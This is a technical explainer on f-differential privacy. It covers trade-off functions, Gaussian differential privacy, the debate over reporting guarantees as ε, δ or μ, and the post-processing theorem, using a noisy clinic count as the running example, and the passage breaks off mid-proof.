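# f-Differential Privacy and Post-Processing: Why Privacy Guarantees Survive Later Computation

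## Differential privacy and the test an attacker faces

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing whether any one person's record was included. Organisations meet it by adding a measured amount of randomness to their results, so that each result would be nearly as likely if one record were missing. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have adopted it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a relatively mature technology that still lacks common standards, and in March 2025 it finalised guidelines for evaluating the differential privacy guarantees that software vendors make.

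*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proposed f-differential privacy, a newer form that measures protection by the errors an attacker cannot avoid when guessing whether a record is in the data. Like the older forms, it survives post-processing. Computation on a published result cannot make that guess easier, as long as the computation uses the private data only through that result.

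Such a standard was needed because the ad hoc methods that organisations had used for years to "anonymise" data repeatedly failed. Reporters at the *New York Times* identified people in search logs that AOL had released, and Narayanan and Shmatikov did the same with film ratings from Netflix. Researchers also showed that aggregate statistics can expose individuals, by recognising participants in genetic studies from published averages and reconstructing individual census records from published tables.

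### A count with noise

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many patients it has. The true count is 101 if Alice's record is in the files and 100 if it is not. If the clinic published the exact count of 101, somebody who already knows the other 100 patients, such as a receptionist, would learn that Alice is a patient. So the clinic adds random noise to the true count, drawn from N(0,1), the normal (or Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and publishes the sum.

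Suppose the published figure is 100.7. That figure is only about 1.2 times as likely with Alice in the files as without her, so the receptionist learns very little. The noise makes the figure slightly less accurate, but it is still within two of the true count about 95% of the time. A larger clinic doesn't need more noise, because Alice also changes a count of 100,000 by one, and an error of one or two hardly matters in a count that size.

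### Neighbouring datasets and sensitivity

Differential privacy is a property of the clinic's procedure, and nobody could tell from 100.7 alone whether the procedure is differentially private. Such a procedure is called a mechanism, which is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and releases an output. All the probabilities come from the mechanism's randomness. The dataset is fixed, so nobody has to assume anything about how patients come to be in it.

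Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record, but definitions of "differ" vary. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues that introduced differential privacy, defines neighbours by replacing one record with another, which keeps the dataset the same size. The 2016 journal version defines them by adding or removing a record. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so a guarantee for adding and removing also covers replacement, but with the privacy parameter ε (defined below) doubled.

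The sensitivity of a statistic is the largest amount by which it can change between two neighbouring datasets. For the clinic count it is 1 under either convention. For a histogram, which sorts people into bins and counts each bin, it is 1 if neighbours differ by an added record and 2 if they differ by a replaced one, since the replacement can take a person out of one bin and put another into a second bin. The number of bins makes no difference. The sensitivity of an average depends on the range of the values. If cholesterol readings can run from 0 to 400, replacing one of 100 patients can move the average by 4. If the readings have no upper limit, the sensitivity is also unlimited, and no fixed amount of noise is enough.

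### ε, δ and two kinds of noise

A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

With δ = 0, no output event can be more than e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour. This factor is about 1.1 for an ε of 0.1 and about 2.7 for an ε of 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy, but too small an ε makes the output useless. Any dataset of n records can be turned into any other by replacing at most n records, one at a time. If ε were much less than 1/n, any two datasets of that size would therefore produce almost the same output distribution, and the output would carry no useful information about the data.

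The 2006 paper met the definition with δ = 0 by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|/λ). The scale λ is the sensitivity divided by ε, so the clinic would use λ = 1/ε. The noise satisfies the definition because, at any output t, the distances |t − 100| and |t − 101| differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

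With Gaussian noise N(0,1) added to the clinic count, an output t is exp(t − 100.5) times as likely with Alice as without her. That ratio is about 12 at t = 103 and 90 at t = 105, and it grows without bound as t increases, so no finite ε works with δ = 0. Such large outputs are rare, and *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) introduced δ to allow for them.

The worst event determines δ for the clinic. At ε = 1, that event is the set of outputs where the ratio exceeds e, which are the figures above 101.5. Its probability is 0.309 with Alice and 0.067 without her. Subtracting e × 0.067 = 0.182 from 0.309 leaves 0.127, so the clinic's mechanism is (1, 0.127)-differentially private. By the exact formula that Dong and colleagues give for Gaussian noise, the mechanism simultaneously satisfies (2, 0.021)- and (3, 0.0015)-differential privacy.

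A δ of 0.127 is far too large for real use. A clinic could pick one of its n patients at random and publish the whole record. This reckless mechanism satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because replacing Alice's record changes the output only when the clinic picks her. Any sensible δ is therefore well below 1/n. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the bound in *Our Data, Ourselves* requires noise with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The running example keeps N(0,1) noise because the arithmetic is easy. The two output distributions, N(100,1) and N(101,1), are one standard deviation apart, a distance written as μ = 1, which Dong and colleagues regard as borderline private.

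### Training a model privately

Gaussian noise also protects the records that train machine-learning models. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, makes many small corrections to a model's parameters. For each training example it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every parameter so as to reduce the model's error on that example. Abadi and colleagues set out the private variant, DP-SGD, in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). In the form that Dong and colleagues analyse, each round has four steps:

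1. Draw a random batch of m examples and compute the gradient of each one separately.
2. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a threshold C, scale it down to length C.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to every coordinate.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that the noisy average indicates.

Clipping in step 2 limits the length of each gradient, as a fixed range limits each cholesterol reading. Gradients have no natural maximum length, so without clipping their average would have no finite sensitivity. When each gradient is clipped before averaging, replacing one example moves the average by at most 2C/m. Ordinary deep learning often clips too, but usually after averaging, which would let a single example dominate the average.

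The noise in step 3 has standard deviation σ · 2C/m, where the trainer chooses σ, so the means of the two possible output distributions are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. At σ = 1, one round exposes an example in the batch no more than the clinic's count exposes Alice. Most examples are not in the batch. When Dong and colleagues trained models on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, they used batches of 256, so a given image took part in roughly one round in 234. Step 4 needs no additional noise because it uses only the noisy average and the parameters from the previous round.

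Privacy loss still accumulates over the rounds. Someone who saw 100 independent releases of the clinic's count could average them and cut the noise to a tenth. Releasing several outputs from the same data is called composition. In the simplest accounting, both parameters are summed, so k releases that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private. That sum overstates the loss when there are many rounds, so Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which keeps a tighter running total.

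### Alice, absent or present

An attacker who reads the clinic's noisy figure of 100.7 faces a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that Alice is absent and the figure came from N(100,1). The alternative is that she is present and it came from N(101,1). We assume the attacker knows the mechanism, the shape of the noise and every record except Alice's, and therefore knows both distributions exactly. Su (2024) defends this assumption in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, arguing that a definition that protects against so strong an attacker is itself strong.

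The attacker makes a type I error, or false alarm, by saying "present" when Alice is absent, and a type II error, or miss, by saying "absent" when she is present. The rates of these errors are usually written α and β, respectively, and 1 − β is the detection rate.

The obvious rule is to say "present" if the published count exceeds 100.5, the midpoint between 100 and 101. If Alice is absent, the rule fails when the noise exceeds 0.5. If she is present, it fails when the noise is −0.5 or lower. Each has probability 0.31, so α = β = 0.31, and the attacker detects Alice 69% of the time when she is present. Tossing a coin would make both error rates 0.5. A more cautious attacker might say "present" only above 101.5, which lowers the false alarm rate to 0.07 but raises the miss rate to 0.69.

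The test concerns only Alice's record. In an example from the journal version of the 2006 paper, the attacker knows that Alice smokes, and a differentially private study shows that smoking is associated with lung disease. The attacker now thinks Alice is at higher risk, and would think so even if she had not taken part. Differential privacy does not prevent such conclusions, since the purpose of the study is to discover them.

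### From two parameters to a curve

The 2006 definition bounds probabilities of events without referring to tests. Wasserman and Zhou connected the two in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (2008, published in print in 2010). They proved that under ε-differential privacy, a test with false alarm rate α has a detection rate of at most e^ε · α. If the clinic used Laplace noise with ε = 1, an attacker with a 5% false alarm rate would detect Alice at most 13.6% of the time. With the N(0,1) noise of the running example, the limit is 26%.

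Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, extended the result to δ and proved that it also runs in reverse. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every rule the attacker might use,

e^ε · α + β ≥ 1 − δ and α + e^ε · β ≥ 1 − δ.

The definition easily implies both inequalities. If E is the set of outputs at which the attacker says "present", the definition becomes 1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ, which rearranges to the first inequality. Choosing the outputs at which the attacker says "absent" gives the second. The cautious rule, with its threshold at 101.5, satisfies the first inequality with equality at ε = 1 and δ = 0.127, since e · 0.067 + 0.691 = 0.873 = 1 − δ.

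The same pair of parameters is loose at the midpoint rule. The two inequalities would allow an attacker to have both error rates at 0.235, but no rule for reading the clinic's count gets both below 0.31. A single pair (ε, δ) bounds the attacker's errors accurately at some false alarm rates and too pessimistically at others, and this slack accumulates under composition. Kairouz and colleagues worked out exactly how far (ε, δ) guarantees can degrade over k releases, and stating their result requires a family of pairs.

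Dong and colleagues concluded that the two-parameter form was unsuitable. Their f-differential privacy, published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 2022, replaces the pair with a function f, a curve that gives a lower bound on the miss rate at every false alarm rate. Their null hypothesis is that Alice is present, the reverse of the one used here, so their type I error is a miss. The reversal does not affect the protection, because the guarantee covers every pair of neighbours in both orders.

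## Trade-off functions and the definition of f-differential privacy

Dong and colleagues replace ε and δ with a curve that gives the lowest miss rate an attacker can reach at each false alarm rate. The attacker has endless rules to choose from. A receptionist reading the clinic's figure, for example, could say "present" above 100.5, above 101.5, or only when the second decimal is a 7. The guarantee has to cover every possible rule, but a theorem from the 1930s reduces the search for the best one to a single kind of rule.

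### The trade-off function

Write P for the distribution of the output when Alice is absent and Q for its distribution when she is present. A rejection rule φ gives each possible output y a number φ(y) between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the attacker says "present" on seeing y. (The attacker is rejecting the null hypothesis that Alice is absent.) Most sensible rules use only 0 and 1. The false alarm rate is the average of φ over outputs drawn from P, and the detection rate is its average over outputs drawn from Q:

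α_φ = E_P[φ] and β_φ = 1 − E_Q[φ].

The trade-off function of P and Q is then

T(P, Q)(α) = inf { β_φ : α_φ ≤ α }.

The symbol inf stands for infimum, the greatest lower bound. Some rule always attains it here, so it is the smallest miss rate among all rules whose false alarm rate is at most α. A higher curve means more privacy. If P and Q are identical, the attacker can only guess, and the curve is the straight line 1 − α. If P and Q have no outputs in common, the curve is zero everywhere.

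In *Rejoinder*, their reply to comments on their paper, Dong, Roth and Su (2021) described this test as a thought experiment that a mechanism's designer can reason through on paper without simulating anything.

### The best rule

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best rule depends only on the likelihood ratio q(y)/p(y), where p and q are the densities of P and Q. The ratio is how many times as likely the output y is with Alice as without her. Under this rule, the attacker says "present" when the ratio exceeds a threshold h, "absent" when it is below h, and "present" with a fixed probability c when it equals h. The attacker chooses h and c so that the false alarm rate equals α.

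The proof is short. Call this rule φ* and let φ be any rival whose false alarm rate is at most α. Consider the product

(φ*(y) − φ(y)) · (q(y) − h·p(y)).

Where q(y) is larger than h·p(y), φ* is 1, so neither factor is negative. Where q(y) is smaller, φ* is 0, so neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its total over all outputs. That total is the detection rate of φ* minus that of φ, minus h times the same difference in false alarm rates. The false alarm rate of φ* is α and that of φ is at most α, so the difference in false alarm rates is at least zero. The difference in detection rates must therefore be at least zero too.

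Pandey, Maleki and Kulkarni (2025), in *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I resolution of the s²=2k conjecture*, state the lemma in this form. The appendix to the 2019 version of Dong and colleagues' paper inverts the ratio in the lemma, although the proofs after it use the ratio correctly.

For two normal distributions the lemma gives the curve in a few lines. Let P be N(0,1) and Q be N(μ,1). The likelihood ratio at x is exp(μx − μ²/2), which rises with x, so a threshold on the ratio is the same thing as a threshold t on x. The attacker says "present" when x > t, and the error rates are

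α = 1 − Φ(t) and β = Φ(t − μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) is at most z. Solving the first equation for t and substituting it into the second gives

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

The clinic's distributions, N(100,1) and N(101,1), are the case μ = 1 shifted by 100, and the shift doesn't change the attacker's error rates. At a false alarm rate of 0.05, t is 1.645, so the attacker says "present" when the figure is above 101.645 and misses Alice with probability Φ(0.645) = 0.74. No other test with that false alarm rate misses her less often. At a false alarm rate of 0.001, the attacker says "present" only when the figure is above 103.09, and detects Alice only 1.8% of the time.

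The probability c matters when a mechanism has only a few possible outputs. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) uses the example of randomised response, a survey method from 1965 for sensitive yes-or-no questions. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, a second flip decides the answer, so each person reports the truth with probability 0.75. An attacker who treats every "yes" as true has a false alarm rate of 0.25 and a miss rate of 0.25. To lower the false alarm rate to 0.1, the attacker has to ignore 60% of the yeses at random, which raises the miss rate to 0.7.

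### Which curves are possible

Dong and colleagues give four conditions that a function f from [0, 1] to [0, 1] must meet to be a trade-off function. Its curve must be convex, it must have no jumps, it must never rise, and f(α) must be at most 1 − α for every α. The upper bound holds because an attacker can ignore the data and guess at random, and convexity holds because an attacker can choose at random between two tests.

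The curve never exceeds 1 − α, because an attacker can ignore the output and say "present" with probability α, which gives a miss rate of 1 − α. The curve cannot rise, because every rule allowed at a false alarm rate of 1% is also allowed at 5%. It is convex because attackers can mix their rules. An attacker with one rule for 1% and another for 5% can flip a fair coin to choose between them, which gives a false alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate halfway between those of the two rules. The best miss rate at 3% can't be higher than that average.

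The other conditions imply continuity everywhere except at α = 0, where Dong and colleagues need the Neyman–Pearson lemma. As the allowed false alarm rate shrinks towards zero, the best rules converge to a rule that never raises a false alarm, and their detection rates approach its detection rate, so the curve cannot jump at zero. It can still start below 1. The clinic that publishes one random patient's whole record has a curve starting at 1 − 1/n, because an attacker who sees Alice's record can say "present" with no risk of being wrong.

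Conversely, any f that meets the four conditions is the trade-off function of some pair. Let P be uniform on [0,1], and let Q have the cumulative distribution function f(1 − x) for x below 1, with the remaining probability, 1 − f(0), at x = 1. Because f is convex, the likelihood ratio rises with x, so the best rule is again a threshold. An attacker who says "present" when x ≥ 1 − α has a false alarm rate of α and a miss rate of f(α). A designer can therefore use any such curve as a guarantee without specifying two distributions.

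### The definition, and why f can be symmetric

A mechanism M is f-differentially private if

T(M(D), M(D′)) ≥ f

at every α and for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′, where M(D) stands for the distribution of the output on D. When f is itself T(P, Q), the guarantee means that telling two neighbours apart from the output is at least as hard as telling P from Q by a single draw.

μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, is the case f = G_μ. A mechanism achieves it by adding Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is the statistic's sensitivity divided by μ. The true statistics of two neighbours differ by at most the sensitivity, so the output distributions are at most μ standard deviations apart, and G_μ only gets lower as μ grows. The clinic's sensitivity and standard deviation are both 1, so its count is 1-GDP. The guarantee is also exact, because the datasets with and without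 Alice attain G₁ at every α. Dong and colleagues consider a μ of up to 0.5 reasonably private. At μ = 3, which they call basically non-private, the attacker can get both error rates down to 0.07.

The definition covers each pair in both orders, so it also limits an attacker whose null hypothesis is that Alice is present. One test can be harder than the other. Suppose the clinic flips a coin to decide whether to count Alice's record, much as DP-SGD draws a random batch. If Alice is in the files, the figure comes from N(100,1) half of the time and from N(101,1) the other half. At a false alarm rate of 5%, an attacker looking for her presence succeeds about 15% of the time, while one looking for her absence succeeds about 9%. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) uses a shifted version of these two distributions to prove that Gaussian noise combined with random sampling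 does not always have a curve of the form G_μ. Some G_μ can still bound such a curve from below.

Swapping P and Q swaps the two kinds of error. This reflects the trade-off curve in the diagonal, turning f into its inverse, f⁻¹(α) = inf{t : f(t) ≤ α}. If a mechanism is f-differentially private for some asymmetric f, the guarantee also holds for the reversed pair, so T(M(D′), M(D)) ≥ f, and reflecting both sides gives T(M(D), M(D′)) ≥ f⁻¹. The mechanism's curves therefore lie on or above both f and f⁻¹, so it satisfies the definition with the symmetric function max{f, f⁻¹}. This strengthens any asymmetric guarantee without changing the mechanism, so Dong and colleagues assume symmetric curves from then on.

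Even the best valid f can leave some slack. In the coin-flip example, a valid f has to lie below the curves for both orders. The pointwise minimum of those curves bends outwards where they cross, at error rates of about 0.41, so it isn't convex and can't be a trade-off function. The best valid f must therefore lie slightly below it. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) avoids this slack by stating guarantees as upper bounds on the detection rate, which may have any shape.

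### One curve, many pairs

The inequalities that Kairouz and colleagues proved, e^ε · α + β ≥ 1 − δ and α + e^ε · β ≥ 1 − δ, already describe a curve. Solve each of them for β, and remember that β cannot be negative:

f_{ε,δ}(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^{−ε}·(1 − δ − α)}.

Since those inequalities are equivalent to the original definition, a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if it is f_{ε,δ}-differentially private.

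The graph of f_{ε,δ} consists of two line segments. The first starts at height 1 − δ and falls with slope −e^ε to a corner where both error rates equal (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). The second falls with slope −e^{−ε} and reaches zero at α = 1 − δ. Randomised response fits this shape exactly, since its curve is f_{ε,0} with ε = ln 3 and its corner is at 0.25. Laplace noise fits less well. At ε = 1, an attacker can reduce equal error rates only to 0.303, whereas f_{1,0} would allow 0.269.

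Gaussian noise gives a smooth curve, so no single pair reproduces it, but a whole family of pairs does. Take a line of slope −e^ε and slide it upwards until it touches the curve from below. It meets the vertical axis at some height 1 − δ, and this δ is the smallest for which the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. As a formula,

δ(ε) = max over α of [1 − f(α) − e^ε·α].

Dong and colleagues write δ(ε) as 1 + f*(−e^ε), where f*(y), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value of yα − f(α) over α. A convex curve is the upper envelope of its tangent lines, so the lines with slope −e^ε for all ε ≥ 0, together with their mirror images in the diagonal, determine the curve. Therefore, for a symmetric f, a mechanism is f-differentially private if and only if it is (ε, δ(ε))-differentially private for every ε ≥ 0. Su describes this family of pairs, the privacy profile, as the dual representation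 of the curve.

For G_μ, the bracket is the detection rate minus e^ε times the false alarm rate. It is largest when the attacker says "present" exactly where the likelihood ratio exceeds e^ε, which means for x > μ/2 + ε/μ. Putting in that threshold gives

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε·Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For the clinic, the threshold is a published figure of 100.5 + ε, and at ε = 1 the formula gives δ = 0.127. Each (ε, δ) pair determines one point on the trade-off curve and its mirror image.

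### What one pair leaves out

Suppose the clinic tells the public only that its count is (1, 0.127)-differentially private. At a false alarm rate of 0.001, that guarantee allows a detection rate of up to e · 0.001 + 0.127, or about 13%. The true limit is 1.8%. Nearly all of the difference comes from δ. A clinic that published Alice's record with probability 0.127 and otherwise published nothing would also satisfy the guarantee, and readers cannot tell that the real clinic never does this.

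A smaller δ changes where the problem occurs. At δ = 0.00001, a common choice in machine learning, the clinic's ε is 4.38. The table gives the highest detection rate that each description allows.

| False alarm rate | True curve, G₁ | (1, 0.127) | (4.38, 0.00001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 13% | 8% |
| 1% | 9% | 15% | 80% |
| 5% | 26% | 26% | 99% |
| 31% | 69% | 79% | 99% |

The pair (1, 0.127) is almost exact at a 5% false alarm rate because its line touches the true curve nearby, at 6.7%. The line for (4.38, 0.00001) touches the curve at a false alarm rate of roughly one in two million, and away from that point it rises far above anything the attacker can achieve. The clinic could instead choose the pair that is exact at a 0.1% false alarm rate, (2.59, 0.005), but that pair allows 67% detection at a 5% false alarm rate.

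### Reporting a curve, μ or a pair

Machine-learning papers usually report one (ε, δ) pair with a small δ, so they have the problem shown in the last column. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an image classifier that De and colleagues trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the training run's true curve limits detection to 61%, but the reported pair gives a limit above 99.9%.

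Gomez and colleagues also object that values of ε are comparable only at the same δ, and researchers often set δ according to the size of the dataset. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, although comparing ε alone would suggest the opposite. They propose reporting μ. Software computes the mechanism's whole curve numerically and finds the smallest μ for which G_μ lies on or below that curve everywhere. For the image classifier, μ is 1.57.

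Gomez and colleagues measure the loss from reporting a summary instead of the true curve by "regret", the distance the true curve has to move down and to the left before it no longer rises above the reported one. For Laplace noise with ε = 1, the regret of reporting ε is about 0.034, the gap between the equal error rates of 0.303 and 0.269. For the classifier, the regret is 0.217 when reporting one (ε, δ) pair and 0.001 when reporting μ. As a rule of thumb, they expect a regret below 0.01 from any DP-SGD run with a noise parameter σ of at least 2 and at least 400 rounds. With a regret that small, μ overstates the largest possible gap between detection rate and false alarm rate by at most two percentage points.

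μ is a poor summary of some other mechanisms. Randomised response with ε = ln 3 satisfies μ-GDP only for μ of about 1.35 or more. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, that μ allows a detection rate of 4%, when the real limit is 0.3%. If all that anybody knows about a mechanism is one pair with δ above zero, no finite μ is safe to report, since the mechanism might sometimes publish a record outright. Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest available guarantee in such cases, for example the curve itself.

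The numerical method gives a valid μ-GDP bound for any number of rounds. Early estimates of μ for DP-SGD were approximations that became accurate only after many rounds, and they could understate the privacy loss. Although μ can be reported with its regret, it is a valid guarantee whatever the regret, so two values of μ are always comparable, unlike two (ε, δ) pairs.

Few people have a feeling for what a given μ means, however, and most existing guidance concerns ε. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) looks for the μ that gives an attacker the same success as a given ε with δ = 0, and finds that it depends on the attacker. Under μ = 1, the detection rate can be 18 times the false alarm rate when the latter is 0.001, and 55 times when it is 0.00001. The paper recommends μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious general rule, and ε/3 where rare events don't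 matter. Some researchers already state their guarantees in μ, as in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026).

Cyffers argues that researchers should use the tighter methods internally but still convert the result to (ε, δ) at the end, because the definition is simple, most tools and results already use it, and every rival definition converts to it. On this view, a slightly loose conversion does little harm because only the order of magnitude of ε matters, and no single number ranks all mechanisms correctly. Cyffers worries more about what the reported number covers. Apple's first deployment advertised an ε of 1 but allowed a budget of 16 per day, and Apple could have made the same misleading claim using μ.

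The reversal that Gomez and colleagues found is weaker evidence against this position than it first appears. Their two mechanisms have μ of 1.26 and 1.31, so ranking them wrongly only confuses two nearly equal guarantees. The table above is a stronger objection to Cyffers. For an attack on the clinic's figure, the pair at δ = 0.00001 gives a limit of 99%, but the true limit is 26%. So a pair may be good enough for a rough comparison of mechanisms, but it is a bad source of limits on attacks.

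When δ = 0, ε has a plain meaning that μ lacks. By Bayes' rule, no output can multiply anyone's odds that Alice is present by more than e^ε, whereas Gaussian noise puts no limit on this factor. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) build on this kind of reasoning in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, where the data holder sets a limit on an adversary's odds of learning something sensitive and converts it into ε.

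Terada and colleagues try to keep both the scale of ε and the accuracy of the trade-off curve. They find the detection limit at a chosen false alarm rate α and report the ε that would give the same limit with δ = 0. For the clinic, this ε is 1.65 at α = 5% and 2.9 at α = 0.1%. Their main case is the redistricting data from the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Critics took this value as a sign of weak protection. Terada and colleagues calculate that the underlying guarantee is equivalent to an ε of 4.25 at α = 1% and 2.94 at α = 5%.

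They also object that μ isn't on the same scale as ε and can rank Laplace and Gaussian noise of equal variance in the wrong order. They accept that a full curve loses no information, but they cite the NIST guidelines on how hard it is to interpret and compare whole functions.

Their own number also needs careful reading, because an ε of 2.94 allows a detection rate of about 95% at a false alarm rate of 5%, although it sounds moderate. Choosing α also gives the reporting organisation some of the freedom it used to have in choosing δ, unless it reports several values. Alongside any of these summaries, the designer of a mechanism such as DP-SGD can publish the curve as a table of numbers, which Gomez and colleagues suggest for researchers who compare mechanisms in detail. Their software computes the table in seconds.

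## The post-processing theorem and its proof

Published figures are rounded, charted and used in other people's models, and an attacker can run them through any software. By the post-processing theorem, no such computation, deterministic or randomised, can lower the trade-off curve if it uses the private data only through the mechanism's output.

Write Proc for the computation. It takes an output y and returns a new output, possibly with some randomness of its own. If y has distribution P, write Proc(P) for the distribution of the result. Dong and colleagues state the theorem as a lemma about any two distributions P and Q:

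T(Proc(P), Proc(Q)) ≥ T(P, Q).

Both sides are curves, and the inequality holds at every false alarm rate. Now let P and Q be the distributions of a mechanism's output on two neighbouring datasets. If M is f-differentially private, then

T(Proc(M(D)), Proc(M(D′))) ≥ T(M(D), M(D′)) ≥ f,

so the combined mechanism Proc∘M, which runs M and then Proc, is f-differentially private with the same f.

### The proof

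An attacker who holds the original output can do the processing at home. Take any test φ on the processed output, and define a test on the original output by

φ′(y) = E[φ(Proc(y))],

where the average is over Proc's own randomness. To carry out φ′, the attacker runs Proc on y, gets some z, and says "present" with probability φ(z). Since φ′(y) always lies between 0 and 1, it is a valid rejection rule.

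If y comes from P, then Proc(y) comes from Proc(P), so averaging φ′ over P gives the same number as averaging φ over Proc(P). The same holds for Q:

E_P[φ′] = E_Proc(P)[φ] and E_Q[φ′] = E_Proc(Q)[φ].

The two tests therefore have the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate, so an attacker with the original output can achieve every pair of error rates that is achievable from the processed output. T(P, Q)(α) is the lowest miss rate over a collection of tests that includes a copy of every test on the processed output, and enlarging a collection cannot raise its minimum. This proves the lemma. The proof doesn't require finding the best test, so it doesn't need the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

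The (ε, δ) version has an equally short proof, which *Dual-Priv Pruning* (2025) gives for deterministic maps. Let E be a set of processed outputs, and let E′ be the set of original outputs that the map sends into E. The processed output lands in E exactly when the original lands in E′, so the (ε, δ) inequality for E′ gives the same inequality for E. For a randomised map, fix its random draws, apply this argument, and average the resulting inequality over the draws. *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) contains a version checked by a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step. A symmetric curve f is equivalent to a family of (ε, δ) pairs, so applying this result to each pair gives a second proof of the theorem for symmetric f.

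### What the proof assumes

The attacker must be able to evaluate φ′ without knowing which dataset is the real one, so Proc has to be the same map on both. Suppose the clinic rounded its figure up when Alice was a patient and down when she wasn't. Then φ′ would have two versions, and the attacker would need to know whether Alice was a patient to choose between them.

Proc's random draws must also be independent of the data given the output. Suppose the clinic kept the noise it drew and a later program subtracted it from the published 100.7. The instruction "subtract the noise" is the same on both datasets. But given an output of 100.7, the noise must have been 0.7 if Alice is absent and −0.3 if she is present, so the program recovers the exact count. Together, the two assumptions mean that, given y, the processed result has the same distribution on D as on D′.

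Some papers, including *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025), call this "data-independent" post-processing. The phrase describes the rule, since the result depends on the data through y. The rule may also branch. An analyst can look at the 100.7 and then choose which analysis to run on it, because that choice is itself a function of y.

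### Computing power, outside knowledge and new attacks

The trade-off function takes its minimum over every rejection rule, however long a rule takes to evaluate, so a faster computer can help an attacker get close to the curve but never below it. Encryption usually gives a weaker assurance because it relies on the attacker being unable to finish a computation in time. For the clinic's count, the best rule is a single comparison with a threshold, so extra computing power doesn't help. For a trained neural network, the likelihood ratio takes far too much computation to evaluate, and real attackers probably do worse than the curve allows.

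The receptionist's list of the other 100 patients is the same whether or not Alice is on file, so an attacker can write it into Proc as a constant. The same goes for newspapers, voter rolls and general facts about who visits clinics. Somebody who saw Alice's car outside may already be nearly sure that she is a patient, and the theorem limits only what the published count can add to that. A second noisy count from the same files uses the private data again, so composition applies. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives two such threats, an adversary's access to public information and later processing of a deployed model, as the reason to train language models with such guarantees.

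Any future attack will still end in a decision computed from the output, so the minimum already includes its decision rule. Su points out that defending against attacks one by one would be endless, and treats post-processing as an axiom that any definition of differential privacy must satisfy.

### Publishing less than the count

Suppose the clinic publishes only whether its noisy count exceeds 100.5, not the count itself. An attacker who guesses "present" whenever the answer is "yes" is using the midpoint rule, which still has a false alarm rate of 0.31 and a detection rate of 0.69.

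An attacker who wants fewer false alarms now has to ignore some of the yeses at random. For a false alarm rate of 0.05, the attacker acts on about 16% of the yeses and detects Alice 0.16 × 0.69 = 11% of the time, so the miss rate rises from 0.74 to 0.89. Random choices like this trace straight lines, so the new curve consists of two line segments, one from (0, 1) to (0.31, 0.31) and one from there to (1, 0). It touches the old curve G₁ at the corner and lies above it everywhere else between the two ends.

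Rounding the noisy count to the nearest whole number does much less. The table gives the attacker's best detection rate.

| False alarm rate | Noisy count | Rounded count | Only "above 100.5?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 8% | 2% |
| 5% | 26% | 24% | 11% |
| 31% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The last column overstates the clinic's privacy, because it holds only when there are exactly 100 other patients. With 99 others, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the count without Alice, so a "yes" is stronger evidence that she is in the data, and an attacker with a 5% false alarm rate detects her 23% of the time. The definition covers every pair of neighbours, so a clinic that fixes the threshold at 100.5 in advance can guarantee a miss rate of only 0.77 at that false alarm rate. The rounded column holds for a clinic of any size, since changing the true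 count by a whole number doesn't change its position between rounding points.

With 100 other patients, each answer, yes or no, is at most 2.24 times as likely on one dataset as on the other, which gives ε = 0.81 with δ = 0. The noisy count has no finite ε with δ = 0. The factor is larger at other clinic sizes and grows without limit as the true count moves away from the threshold. *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) constructs a randomised map that removes δ for all neighbouring pairs at once, turning an (ε, δ) guarantee into an (ε + ε′, 0) guarantee.

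### When nothing is lost

If the clinic published twice its noisy count, the attacker would halve it. In general, suppose some map Inv undoes Proc. The theorem applies to Inv as well, so

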